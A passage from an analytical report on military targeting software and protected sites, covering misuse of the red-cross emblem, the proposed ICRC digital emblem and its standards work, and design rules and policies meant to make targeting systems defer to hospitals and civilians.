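If software always held fire when it detected a red cross, fighters could learn to rely on that, and more of them might use the emblem falsely. Soldiers who respect the emblem already create the same temptation, but software would be more predictable. In the example above, if half of the 2,000 military vehicles adopted the emblem, a force that always held fire when it detected the emblem would spare 450 medical vehicles and 375 other civilian ones, but also 1,000 lawful targets, some of which would later deliver ammunition that kills people.

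Criminal penalties alone are a weak remedy for false use of emblems. States have a duty to repress misuse, but they may be reluctant to punish their own forces for an operation that worked. In Colombia, Uribe indicated that the man in the bib would face no official sanction. Armed groups that already ignore the law have little reason to fear another charge.

Human review helps more, because a hold need not be permanent. The software can withhold an attack and pass the suspected abuse to a person, who can seek more evidence, arrange a warning and approve an attack if the conditions are met. A false emblem would then delay an attack but not give immunity from one. A delay of a few hours matters little when the suspected command post is in a building, but it may be long enough for a lorry to reach the front. Reviewers would have to work quickly in such cases, and they would be of little use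 if they accepted every accusation.

The two errors also differ in their consequences. A force that wrongly spares a lorry may find it again the next day, but it cannot undo a strike on an ambulance. Even if every non-medical vehicle in the first example carried a false emblem, 4.5 per cent of the marked vehicles would be medical, which is well above the 1 per cent threshold for holding fire under the illustrative 99-to-1 rule.

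That ratio does not suit every situation. If a marked vehicle is driving at a checkpoint and soldiers have good reason to think it is full of explosives, holding fire by mistake could get them killed within seconds. Always deferring to the emblem is therefore hard to defend for troops facing an immediate attack, but much easier for planned strikes, where a person has time to investigate the suspicion.

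### Could a machine judge that protection has ended?

Software could check some of the conditions. It could look up whether anyone has recorded a warning and whether the time limit has passed, show the date of the last evidence of misuse, and test whether the aim point is in the right part of the hospital. A sensor might also detect gunfire from a window.

The purpose of an activity is much harder to detect. Jourdan asks whether a medical unit is near a military objective to shield it or just because the wounded are there. An ambulance blocking a bridge keeps its protection if it has broken down, but may lose it if the crew is blocking the bridge deliberately. An aerial image might look the same in both cases.

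Another of Jourdan's examples is a hospital basement containing communications equipment. The same enemy used similar equipment in basements to coordinate fighting in a previous war, but hospitals often use such equipment too, and there is no evidence of how this equipment is being used now. Jourdan considers the advantage of destroying it too speculative to justify an attack. A model trained on the earlier war might give the basement a high score because it resembles the basements used then.

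The warning exists partly to resolve such questions. OHCHR notes that it lets a hospital's managers answer unfounded allegations and provide evidence against them. Nasser hospital's explanation was that the armed men were police. Whether or not that was true, a camera could not have provided the explanation. Someone would have had to ask the hospital and judge whether to believe the reply. A machine that inferred loss of protection from sensor data alone would have skipped that step.

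## The digital emblem: how it works and what it could do for targeting

Anyone can paint a red cross on a lorry, so an attacker who sees one has to judge whether it is genuine. A digital emblem would carry a cryptographic signature that software could check almost instantly. The Red Cross began developing the idea to protect hospitals' computer systems from hackers, and the current standards work covers only systems with a domain name. A digital emblem would not prevent a bombing today, although engineers could extend the technique to buildings and vehicles.

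### Why computer systems need a mark

Hackers have repeatedly broken into the systems of aid groups. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026), a 2022 attack hit ICRC servers holding the personal data of more than 515,000 people, and an attack on the World Food Programme in May 2026 exposed data about 600,000 households in Gaza.

The law already protects such systems in wartime. D'Cunha and Vignati explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that the duty to "respect and protect" medical services goes further than the ban on attacks and also prohibits deleting patient records or interfering with medical equipment. Lawyers still disagree over whether data counts as an "object" under the general rules on attacks, but this matters little for medical data because the duty covers it either way.

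A hospital's server can look like any other. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding et al., 2025) cites an ICRC example in which one state's malware spreads automatically through the computers that manage its enemy's military supplies. The operators discover that some systems in its path carry digital emblems and belong to a hospital, so they change the malware to leave those systems alone. A human intruder might recognise patient files even without an emblem, but a program looks only for what its programmers specified. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* argues that machine-readable signals will matter more as cyber operations become more automated.

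### The project so far

The ICRC has worked on the idea with research institutions since 2020 and published a comparison of designs in 2022. One early design put the mark in a file name, a network address or a domain name, which is cheap but easy to copy. After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose to concentrate on a system that uses signatures, the Authentic Digital Emblem or ADEM (described in the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*). It developed the prototype with the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

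On 31 October 2024, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where the states party to the Geneva Conventions meet the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, adopted a resolution on the digital emblem. It encouraged the ICRC to keep consulting on the emblem but did not commit states to respect it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of volunteers that writes many of the internet's basic technical standards, chartered a working group on digital emblems in May 2025. The group's charter, in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, requires it to finish a list of requirements, then an overall architecture, and only then a protocol. The group had planned to issue its final call for comments on the requirements in November 2025. Slides from IETF (2026) show that it was still handling those comments on 23 July 2026, when the chairs wanted to move on to the architecture.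 At that point, ADEM was still an individual proposal that the group had not adopted.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, could give the standards formal recognition among governments. One of its study groups announced in ITU-T's *LS on initiation of two new work items on digital emblem* (2026) that it had started two technical reports in December 2025. One covers law-of-war emblems and is due in January 2028. The other covers industrial equipment that its owners have wrongly exposed to the internet, where an emblem might give them time to disconnect it. The working group answered in IETF's *Reply to LS on initiation of two new work items on digital emblem* (2026) that neither report should overlap with its own work.

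On 9 July 2026, the ICRC launched the project's second phase at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva. Several national Red Cross societies had already tested the prototype, but Swissinfo reports that testing and refining it will take several more years. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) mentions the basic open question of who could certify that an organisation is humanitarian. Nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost its users, either.

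Progress since the launch has been mostly diplomatic. On 2 November, organisers of an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, presented the project as one of their "outstanding cases" (ICRC, *The Digital Emblem*, 2026).

States would also have to write the emblem into law. They could amend Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which would not bind the United States, or negotiate a fourth protocol, which would take longer.

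### How a check would work

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out how ADEM would use such signatures. For a hospital's server, a check would go roughly like this:

1. *Authorisation.* An authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement. It links the hospital's public key to the hospital's name and confirms that the hospital may issue emblems. It can also restrict those emblems to certain network addresses and set a maximum lifetime.
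2. *Publishing the key.* The hospital obtains a web certificate that ties the key to its internet name. The certificate appears in public logs, so the hospital cannot later deny that the key was its own.
3. *Signing.* The hospital signs an emblem that lists the domain names or network addresses it covers, with a start and an expiry time. The emblem in Linker's example lasts about 31 days.
4. *Lookup.* An attacker picks a server and looks for its emblem, for instance in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses.
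5. *Validation.* The attacker's software checks the signatures and the dates. It also checks that the emblem covers this server and stays within the limits of the endorsement.
6. *Decision.* If everything is in order, the attacker leaves the server alone.

Validation gives one of eight results, ranging from an emblem with no signature to one endorsed by an authority the attacker trusts. Attackers decide which keys to trust. If an army distrusts the enemy government that endorsed a hospital, its software will report the emblem as correctly endorsed but from an untrusted source. A further endorsement by a neutral organisation could then help the hospital. Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem that has only a signature from an unknown key, because anyone could produce such a signature.

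A digital emblem can tell attackers that a server is protected, but no software can make them respect it. A server without an emblem is not a lawful target for that reason alone, just as a building is not one merely because its roof is unmarked.

### The requirements and the reasons for them

The working group's July 2026 requirements draft covers uses as varied as hazardous waste and diplomatic pouches. For emblems under the law of war, *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) starts from the attacker's interests. Attackers will look for emblems only if they are confident that their targets cannot fake protection and that checking will not reveal a planned attack.

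Digital signatures help detect fake emblems. In the earlier example, in which only 49 per cent of marked vehicles were medical, signatures that stopped nine in ten of the fakes would have raised the figure to 90 per cent. But signatures do not stop authorised users from misusing the emblem. A hospital could sign an emblem for a server that also carries military traffic, although Fainchtein and colleagues limit these emblems to services with only protected purposes.

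Checks must be undetectable because a defender could otherwise attach emblems to its systems and see who looked them up, which would warn it of a possible attack. People on the ground don't know when a pilot has noticed a red cross, and D'Cunha and Vignati want the digital version to work the same way. The draft does allow some parties to see a lookup if the attacker can hide among enough other users, for example by sending the query through a busy public DNS server.

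The ban on a central authority follows existing practice. Under the Geneva Conventions, each state or other competent authority authorises its own medical services, and no world body approves every red cross. D'Cunha and Vignati add that local control lets the responsible authority decide when and where an emblem is safe to display. The drawback is that attackers have to decide whether to trust many different authorities, including their enemy's. A central register would be simpler to check, but anyone who hacked it or gained political control of it could undermine every emblem in the world.

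Removability lets hospitals withdraw an emblem they decide has become dangerous. Fainchtein and colleagues define it strictly, requiring that after removal nobody can find out that the system ever had an emblem. Expiry is not enough, since an expired emblem still identifies a hospital. It is hard to see how signed emblems could fully meet this standard, because anyone who has saved a copy can show that it was genuine. ADEM's public certificate logs are also permanent, so they would reveal that an organisation had once set up ADEM, though not which servers it had marked.

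Designers must also assume that someone will eventually steal a private key. The draft suggests that authorities revoke stolen keys or issue credentials that expire quickly. A thief with the hospital's key could keep signing new emblems until the endorsement expired or the authority revoked it, so short-lived emblems alone are not enough. The limits in ADEM's endorsements would contain some of the damage, since a thief could not protect a server in a barracks with a key endorsed only for the hospital's addresses.

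### Why a hospital cannot prove that the attacker looked

After the strikes on Kunduz and Minab, much of the legal argument was about what the attackers knew. A digital emblem seems well suited to settling such questions, since computers can log every request. Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish three levels of proof:

- *Presence:* the emblem was available and valid at the time of the attack.
- *Access:* the attacker also retrieved it.
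- *Verification:* the attacker also checked that it was genuine.

If an army can check a hospital's digital emblem without being detected, the hospital can't have proof that it did. Any hospital record that could show a court that a particular army had looked up the emblem could also have warned the hospital at the time. Attackers can keep their own records, but they have little reason to hand over one showing that they saw the emblem and attacked anyway.

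Attackers who follow the rules may want to prove that they looked for an emblem and found none. Liskij and colleagues describe unforgeable proof of such a check as an open problem.

A hospital can therefore expect, at most, to prove that its emblem was present. That proof would still be useful, because an attacker who skipped an easy check would struggle to claim to have done "everything feasible" to verify the target. But it conflicts with removability, because the hospital can only show later that it had an emblem if a record of the emblem survives somewhere, and an enemy might find that record.

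Other users want checks to be detectable. A customs service, for example, may need a signed record of which officer checked a diplomatic pouch. *DIEM Architecture Example* (Jensen, 2026) proposes that the standard for each type of emblem must specify whether it forbids detectable checks, requires them or does neither.

### Three designs

ADEM marks a network address rather than a particular machine. Liskij and colleagues point out that a dishonest network administrator could therefore disguise a military computer by giving it a hospital's address or routing its traffic through a hospital server. The signature would still be valid, and an attacker would wrongly spare the computer.

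Their alternative, the Oblivious Digital Token, comes from the protected device itself. An organisation such as the ICRC first installs a small program in a secure area of the device's processor, which even the device's own operating system cannot tamper with. The check then works as follows:

1. The attacker secretly breaks into a device and plants a small program, called an agent.
2. The agent opens an ordinary encrypted connection to a server that the attacker controls.
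3. The secure area adds a signed token to the connection, as it does to every encrypted connection that the device starts. The token includes a fingerprint of part of the memory of whichever program opened the connection.
4. The attacker, who knows what the agent's memory should contain, calculates the expected fingerprint. If the two match, the agent and the secure area must be on the same device.

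A military computer using the hospital's address would fail this test because its agent would not be on the same device as the secure area. The check is also hidden, because the secure area treats all connections alike and the attacker's part of the exchange looks like the random data that any server sends. Liskij and colleagues proved the link between token and device with an automated tool for analysing security protocols. In their prototype, tokens increased connection setup time from about 20 to 164 milliseconds.

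Tokens need special hardware, though, and do not work on the virtual machines that cloud companies rent out. Some known attacks can extract keys from secure processors, and a stolen key would let someone clone the token. Most awkwardly, attackers have to break into a device before they can check whether it is protected. D'Cunha and Vignati count compromising the ICRC's databases as a violation in itself, so breaking into a protected device to check might already be illegal. Liskij and colleagues reply in effect that states already scout their targets this way, and they suggest that organisations could use ADEM and tokens together. Attackers could then check from outside with ADEM and break in only if they found no emblem.

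The third design, Whiteflag, is the only one made for physical sites. It is a messaging protocol for parties to a conflict and neutral organisations. Devitt and colleagues, who include one of its developers, propose a network in which people and machines use it to exchange messages about protected sites, infrastructure and emergencies. The messages would go on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is copied across many computers and hard to alter. The network would combine the messages with other information and record who reported what.

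| | ADEM | Oblivious Digital Tokens | Whiteflag on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | Domain names and network addresses | Individual devices | Physical sites and infrastructure |
| Who makes the mark | The hospital, with an authority's endorsement | A secure area in the device | Anyone taking part who posts a message |
| Where the attacker checks | Network records | Inside the device | A copy of the ledger |
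| Main weakness | An unprotected machine can borrow a marked address | The attacker has to break in first | Nobody can withdraw a message completely |

A force with its own copy of a Whiteflag ledger could read it without alerting anyone, and a permanent record would make it easy to prove that a hospital had announced its location. But a permanent record cannot meet Fainchtein and colleagues' definition of removability. A ledger also cannot show whether a message was true when someone posted it. If a clinic enters the wrong coordinates, every participant's copy will contain the error, even though the message is authentic.

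### Why it would not stop a missile

The IETF group's charter ties each emblem to a fully qualified domain name, which is a system's complete name on the internet, such as records.hospital.example. It excludes the design of close-range methods such as QR codes and Bluetooth. At a meeting in October 2025, one participant objected that the group would need numerical network addresses as well as domain names (IETF's *Minutes interim-2025-diem-01* (2025)). Those writing the draft did not object to adding them, but the July 2026 version still requires a domain name.

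A digital emblem tied to a network address would not help a bomber crew identify a hospital. The hospital's domain name may lead to a server in a data centre abroad, so a valid emblem on that server does not reliably identify the building where the patients are. Aid convoys are even harder to mark this way, because a lorry may have no domain name.

The group told the ITU in its reply that later versions may include other ways of finding emblems, and the requirements draft lists places and things among the assets that can carry one. Some of the draft's other uses already involve geography. An emblem for a civil flight would include its planned route and current position. An emblem for internationally protected wetlands would let people check whether a location has that status, which is very close to what targeting software needs to know about an aim point.

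### What an emblem for buildings and convoys would need

The most obvious addition to the emblem is a location. For a hospital, this should be the outline of the grounds, because a single point at the gate would cause the same errors as it does in a no-strike list. To limit abuse, an authority could use an ADEM endorsement to restrict a hospital's key to a certain piece of land, as it can already restrict a key to certain network addresses. Copying the emblem to a depot across town would then be pointless, because the copy would still contain the hospital's coordinates. This is an advantage over a simple radio beacon, which someone could carry to the depot.

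Digital emblems are harder to use for vehicles. A convoy's emblem could contain a signed route with times, but a delay at a checkpoint would make the times wrong, and the drivers would need a connection to issue a new emblem. A military lorry could also join the convoy and benefit from its emblem, much as a military computer can benefit from a hospital's emblem by using the hospital's address.

The emblem would also need a validity period. A short one limits the use of stolen keys and stops old entries from piling up, but a besieged hospital may be unable to renew its emblem in time. Suppose a hospital issues 30-day emblems and replaces them every 15 days. It always has at least 15 days left, enough to last through a two-week blackout. With 24-hour emblems replaced every 12 hours, a single day without a connection would leave it unmarked. Expiry should prompt someone to check on the hospital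 and should never count as a sign that protection has ended.

Crews must also be able to check emblems offline. The gunship at Kunduz lost its data connection, so a system that needed the internet would not have worked. The requirements draft does not assume internet access, so a force could load emblems and the authorities' public keys onto an aircraft before take-off. Storage would not be an obstacle, since 100,000 emblems would fit in 400 megabytes if each took up 4 kilobytes with its endorsements. Downloading the whole set would also avoid revealing which hospital the force was interested in. But the copy would lack emblems for clinics that opened after the download, and the crew would not know about keys revoked during the flight.

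Finally, emblems would have to reach the no-strike list. Software could turn each valid emblem into a proposed entry and compare it with the target list. The entry could expose an error in the intelligence database that supplies the targets, because it would come from a different source. Analysts would still have to check the emblem's claim, because a hostile government might endorse a hospital outline that includes a barracks. The signature would identify who made the claim but would not prove that the building was a hospital. If the claim were false, knowing who made it would help in a later prosecution for perfidy or misuse of the emblem.

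### Which attacks it might have prevented

Even with these additions, the emblem would probably not have covered the school at Minab, because the IETF group does not intend to create digital emblems that have no physical counterpart. The same restriction would exclude the World Central Kitchen cars in Gaza. Fainchtein and colleagues, however, mention schools as a possible future use.

The case that a digital emblem would have helped at Kunduz is better, but not strong. A set of emblems stored on the gunship could have identified the hospital, but so could a stored no-strike list. MSF also might not have used the digital emblem, since most medical aid groups prefer their own logos even when they could get authorisation for a red cross or red crescent.

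The digital emblem might have helped most at the Red Cross warehouses in Kabul. The ICRC could have published a signed outline of its buildings, so US planners would not have had to work out for themselves who was using them.

The digital emblem also looks promising for urgent strikes. Devitt and colleagues report that most attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition came from dynamic targeting, in which forces choose targets at short notice, and that procedures for checking the no-strike list may not suit such operations. Software could check a stored emblem automatically without delaying the strike. But this would help only forces that want to avoid hospitals. Devitt and colleagues list awareness, intent and capability as the conditions for following the law, and an emblem contributes mainly to awareness.

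### The risk of drawing attack

A signed list of hospitals with exact outlines would also help an enemy who wanted to destroy them. Medical workers in Syria feared that the UN's notification system would be used this way, and Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that an emblem may make an attack more likely. Even if visibility protects medical services on average, as the ICRC argues, it may endanger a particular clinic.

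Whether a hospital should use a digital emblem depends on how much the emblem would reveal and who the enemy is. Suppose a hospital has a 2 per cent chance each year of being hit by mistake, and an emblem would halve it. The emblem is worth having if it raises the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by less than one percentage point. A large city hospital is already on public maps, so an emblem would reveal almost nothing new. But if the enemy is bombing hospitals, an emblem could easily raise the chance of a deliberate attack on an unmarked basement clinic by more than one point.

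On a network, the clinic has some control over this risk because it can remove its emblem. It would have much less control over stored locations, because it could not withdraw copies that the enemy had already downloaded, and an expired emblem would still contain the clinic's coordinates. The requirements draft mentions encryption and access controls for sensitive emblems, which could restrict locations to selected armed forces. Those forces would have to identify themselves to get the data, but they could still hide their intentions by downloading the complete set every day, whether or not they planned an attack. Any force on the list could also misuse the data.

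## Design rules that make a system defer

A digital emblem, a no-strike entry or a phone call from a hospital protects patients only if the targeting system reacts to it. Seven rules would have made the system react in most of the failures from Belgrade to Minab, though none would restrain an armed force that wants to hit hospitals. Several of the rules already exist as optional settings or lines in manuals, but no armed force is known to have made all seven binding.

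### Rules for the records

Protected status should be a fixed bar instead of one more piece of evidence to weigh. In the earlier fusion example, a building correctly reported as a school still scored 76 per cent as "military", and one more copy of the old record would have raised that to 94, above the threshold for recommending a strike. With a fixed bar, the software recommends a target only if two conditions hold:

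Recommend = (score ≥ threshold) AND (no protected entry)

No number of reports can change the second condition, because only an authorised person can remove the entry. A wrong entry blocks a lawful target completely, so the removal procedure has to be quick. A no-strike entry, a notification or a valid digital emblem should bar the target outright, because each is a claim that someone has made and can answer for. An image detector's score is only an estimate, so it should hold the target until a person has reviewed it.

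An expiry date on target records might have protected the school at Minab. A fixed bar would not have, because the school apparently had no entry on the no-strike list. Each target record would show when someone last checked it against current evidence, and after a set period the software would not send it for approval until someone had checked it again. A block like this is much harder to bypass than a warning, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Iran war. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, explains in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that such platforms can already flag the age of data and prompt users to verify it with newer images. Bo argues that failing to configure these functions properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

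The earlier model of ageing records gives a rough idea of how long a record should last. If sites change use at a rate λ per year, and a force accepts that a share p of its records may be wrong, the longest safe interval between checks is:

t = −ln(1 − p) / λ

With p at 1 per cent and λ at 1 per cent, t is about a year. For surplus buildings at the edge of a base, λ might be 5 per cent, and t falls to about ten weeks. The reported US practice of revalidating targets every three to five years would be too slow for either. It could also have missed a second building at Minab, a public clinic on the base. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the strikes also hit this clinic, which had been walled off only around 2024 and opened in 2025.

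Checking 10,000 records once a year, at 30 minutes each, would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time analysts. Checking them all every ten weeks would take about 14 analysts. Checking hundreds of thousands of potential targets this way would be hard to justify. It makes more sense to apply the block when someone puts a site on a strike list, because the force then has to check only the records it uses.

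The recheck should automatically look up each aim point on public maps and in registers of schools and hospitals, and compare the newest image with the one on which the target record was based. This is the rule most likely to have saved the Minab school, which appeared on Google Maps. It might also have prevented the embassy strike in Belgrade, since the embassy's correct address was in the phone book. But public maps contain mistakes, and anyone can edit some of them, so an enemy could label a barracks as a clinic. A match should therefore suspend a target rather than permanently rule it out. As with digital emblems, forces should download the full maps and registers in advance so that individual lookups don't reveal their targets.

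### Rules for the last minutes

A simple program reports "no conflict" when a site has no entry on the no-strike list, and it may do the same when the whole list is missing. The software should block the weapon from firing if it cannot read a current list. This rule would have stopped the gunship at Kunduz, whose crew had taken off without the list.

It is better for the rule to require a stored copy of the no-strike list that is below a certain age, and to use the data link only for updates. If the rule required a live link, an enemy with a jammer could stop every strike. The rule would still block air support for troops under fire if the aircraft had no valid copy. Those troops need an exception, but even then someone can radio the coordinates to a headquarters that can check them against the list.

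Just before firing, the software should repeat the distance check using the weapon's actual aim point. This check could have caught the gunship's error at Kunduz. The main drawback is that crews would abandon some strikes because of false alarms. The rule is weaker for cruise missiles, which can fly for more than an hour after launch. They would also need a way to receive a cancellation in flight.

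### Overrides and a way to call a stop

Someone must be able to overrule these holds, or a single bad record could leave soldiers without help. The system should log who overrode which warning, when, and on what evidence. At two minutes per entry, explaining overrides for 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours, which is little for a campaign that took weeks to plan. With such a log, each commander who used old intelligence on Iran would have had to sign a reason, and investigators would have had a record to start from, but the commanders could still have used the intelligence. The likely failure is that staff paste "operational necessity" into every field. Banning bulk overrides and sending a sample of the reasons to a reviewer outside the chain of command would make that harder.

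The last rule gives aid groups a telephone line or radio channel to an officer who can see all current strikes on a map and has authority to pause them. At Kunduz, such an officer could have stopped the firing within five minutes of the first call, 14 minutes before it actually ended. An enemy could call and pretend to be a doctor, so aid groups would need a code, which they could receive when they report their locations. A caller without a code might still deserve a pause of a few minutes while the officer checks the no-strike list. The channel needs staff day and night, and some pauses will let fighters escape.

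### One target, step by step

Suppose a militia stores rockets in a former bus depot with an eastern and a western building. The intelligence record, last checked four years ago, describes the entire depot as a military store.

1. *Proposal.* The depot gets a fusion score of 95 per cent. Its record is past a one-year limit, so the software does not send it to the commander.
2. *Comparison.* The software fetches last week's satellite image and a public map. A new wall separates the two buildings, and the map marks the eastern one as a clinic.
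3. *Correction.* An analyst finds the clinic's website, adds the outline of its grounds to the no-strike list and removes the eastern building from the target record. Recent images show armed guards unloading rockets at the western building, so the analyst renews that part.
4. *Distance check.* Planners choose an aim point 60 m from the clinic's wall. The weapon's radius *r* is 35 m and the safety margin *kσ* is 15 m. Since 60 m is more than the combined 50 m, there is no conflict.
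5. *Approval.* The commander approves the western building, and the aircraft takes off with that morning's no-strike list on board.
6. *Last check.* The crew aims at the eastern building by mistake. The distance *d* is now zero, so the software withholds the bomb. The crew corrects the aim, and the second check passes.
7. *Strike.* The officer on the stop channel can see the attack on a map. If the clinic calls, the officer can tell the crew to hold any further bombs.

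Suppose instead that the clinic closed last year and the militia moved its rockets into the eastern building. The map is out of date, the website is still online, and the image shows only a wall and a few parked cars. The software puts the eastern building on hold at the second step, and the analyst cannot confirm the closure until the next afternoon. Overnight, lorries take away 40 rockets, and the militia later fires some of them at a town.

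The rules prevented a strike on the eastern building, which was a lawful target, and people may have died as a result. But the evidence at the time was the same as in the first version, where the building was a working clinic. A commander willing to override the hold on that evidence would have bombed the clinic. The better remedy is to shorten the delay, for instance by sending a drone to watch the entrance for an hour.

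### Weapons that can only refuse

The rules described so far run in the planning software or on the aircraft. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose putting a final check in the weapon itself. They call this "minimally-just" AI and contrast it with "maximally-just" systems, such as Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype that judges whether a proposed lethal action complies with the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

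Galliott and Scholz argue that a machine that decides what it may attack has to reason about proportionality, which is hard even for lawyers. A machine that only has to recognise a few things it must not attack, such as a red cross, a stored hospital location or a person surrendering, has a much narrower job. It also cannot choose targets of its own, because it can only cancel an order that a person has given. They conclude that militaries are morally obliged to fit such checks, while the more ambitious systems are optional at best and may prove unethical.

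In this design, the weapon receives its target from outside. If its sensor then finds a protected object or behaviour that the planners did not expect, the weapon switches to a failsafe and logs the event. The failsafe applies only to unexpected findings, so if a commander has already determined that a hospital with a red cross has lost its protection, the weapon will carry out the attack. This limits what an enemy can gain from a false emblem, but the weapon will not stop an attack if the commander has wrongly dismissed a real one.

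Galliott and Scholz want the check to become a recommended standard in the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. They would also publish the code and training images so that poorer states could use them and researchers could look for ways to fool the check.

Hinck and colleagues suggest that a weapon that detects an emblem could disable itself or prompt a person to abort. Either response carries some risk in flight, because the missile still has to come down somewhere. The idea would not have helped in the two main cases. At Kunduz, the gunship's crew could not readily see an emblem, and the treaties provide no sign for a school like the one at Minab. The idea fits the Red Cross warehouses in Kabul better, since they had large crosses on their roofs, but it would have worked only if the bombs had carried cameras and could have steered away in time.

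Opponents of autonomous weapons object more broadly that a weapon said to spare hospitals sounds humane, which could make autonomous weapons in general more acceptable and a ban harder to achieve. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) comes close to this view when it calls claims that AI makes war less deadly for civilians "increasingly detached from reality", citing a correlation between the use of AI and higher casualties. That correlation is weak evidence about a device that can only block attacks, because forces may use more AI in their heaviest campaigns and the systems in question mostly help to find targets.

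Galliott and Scholz reply that a ban on AI in weapons could block a function that would save lives. They read a 2017 letter from Australian researchers, part of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as a call for a complete ban. But a treaty could prohibit weapons that choose their own targets and still allow an ordinary guided missile to abort a strike, so the two sides could agree in principle. The political worry is harder to dismiss, and Galliott and Scholz do not help their case by describing the life-saving device as "an autonomous weapon system equipped with AI".

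People may also rely on the device and become less careful. If 10 protected sites slip past the reviewers and the weapons catch half of them, 5 remain. If the reviewers relax and let 20 through, 10 remain, as many as without the device. Devitt and colleagues, who include Scholz, call the technology a safety net and want it as one part of a systematic overhaul of targeting. But they take the arrival of AI in war as a given, which many critics dispute.

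### Lewis's proposals

Larry Lewis, another member of that group, co-wrote *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), which draws on about 2,000 real incidents that their research organisation, CNA, has analysed. In about half of the cases in Afghanistan, US forces had mistaken civilians for valid targets, rather than harming civilians near a valid target as they had assumed. A more precise weapon does not prevent this kind of harm, because the error is in identifying the target.

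Lewis and Ilachinski recommend starting with four kinds of alert:

- The software recognises a red cross or red crescent that the operator may have missed.
- It notices people or vehicles entering the target area. Operators often zoom in just before firing and can no longer see who is approaching.
- It compares the images behind the collateral damage estimate with newer ones and points out changes, such as extra cars beside a building.
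- It warns that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one that the force was originally tracking.

These alerts go to the operator or the chain of command, so they are milder than a weapon that will not fire. Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest an automated pause when certain risk factors appear, to build in what they call tactical patience, which means using the available time to look again. In one of their examples, a helicopter crew thought two people were planting a bomb in a road. The crew had no need to fire at once, moved to another angle and saw that the two people were children digging.

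Another proposal is to collect evidence of innocence. Before the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the aid worker's car had stopped at the office of a humanitarian organisation. The US military records visits to suspected enemy locations, but Lewis and Ilachinski found no matching process for visits that suggest a person is harmless. A map layer of aid offices, clinics and schools could support one, using much the same data as a no-strike list.

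AI is unlikely to eliminate civilian harm, and rules meant to reduce that harm can increase it. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots at checkpoints because a few had hurt civilians. Harm to civilians then rose overall, since soldiers had lost one of their only ways to warn drivers. A rule that makes a system pause or block a strike could backfire similarly, for example if crews switched to a less accurate weapon without that check.

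Lewis and Ilachinski consider a lack of will the larger obstacle, because they saw no military seeking equipment for its ability to protect civilians. Four years later, Just Security still described AI tools for civilian protection as underfunded.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan

Someone has to check the expired records and answer the stop channel. In the United States, part of that work belonged to the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. Congress required a policy on civilian harm in 2018, and the Pentagon adopted an action plan in 2022 after damaging press reports about botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the plan called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations and deeper risk analysis before an attack. Bowman and colleagues add that the programme's teams worked with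 commanders to make sure targets were military, and helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools.

In early 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the top commanders how to shrink the civilian-protection programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports their replies. Nine commanders chose the mildest option, a 65 per cent cut in staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth still cut the programme from a little under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but it entered the Iran war with one.

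The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and collected data, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that it also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant may well help nine people work faster, but without the records it will have less data to draw on.

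The administration mainly argues that such restraints make the military less effective. Hegseth told senior officers that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". Officials told ProPublica that he considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Spokesman-Review reports that he had earlier said restrictive rules made enemies harder to defeat. The acting Army secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

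The claim of redundancy has some basis, because US doctrine already requires planners to verify their targets. Central Command's warning is more persuasive because it came from the people choosing the targets. No one has proven that the cuts contributed to the Minab strike. The record was already wrong when the plan began, and the programme did not correct it in the years it had its staff.

In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed partly reversing the cuts by restoring 70 full-time posts. He also proposed moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Before the cuts, the work cost an estimated $80 million a year. Colby wrote in a memo that the smaller staff could handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which come after a strike. The proposal would also let regional commands rebuild their teams, which matters more for no-strike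 lists.

### The directive, the defence bill and international rules

Directive 3000.09 of 2023, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires human oversight of autonomous weapons (Small Wars Journal, 2026). It also requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator if it cannot complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. But the directive is about weapons, and Maven recommends targets to people who then order the strikes.

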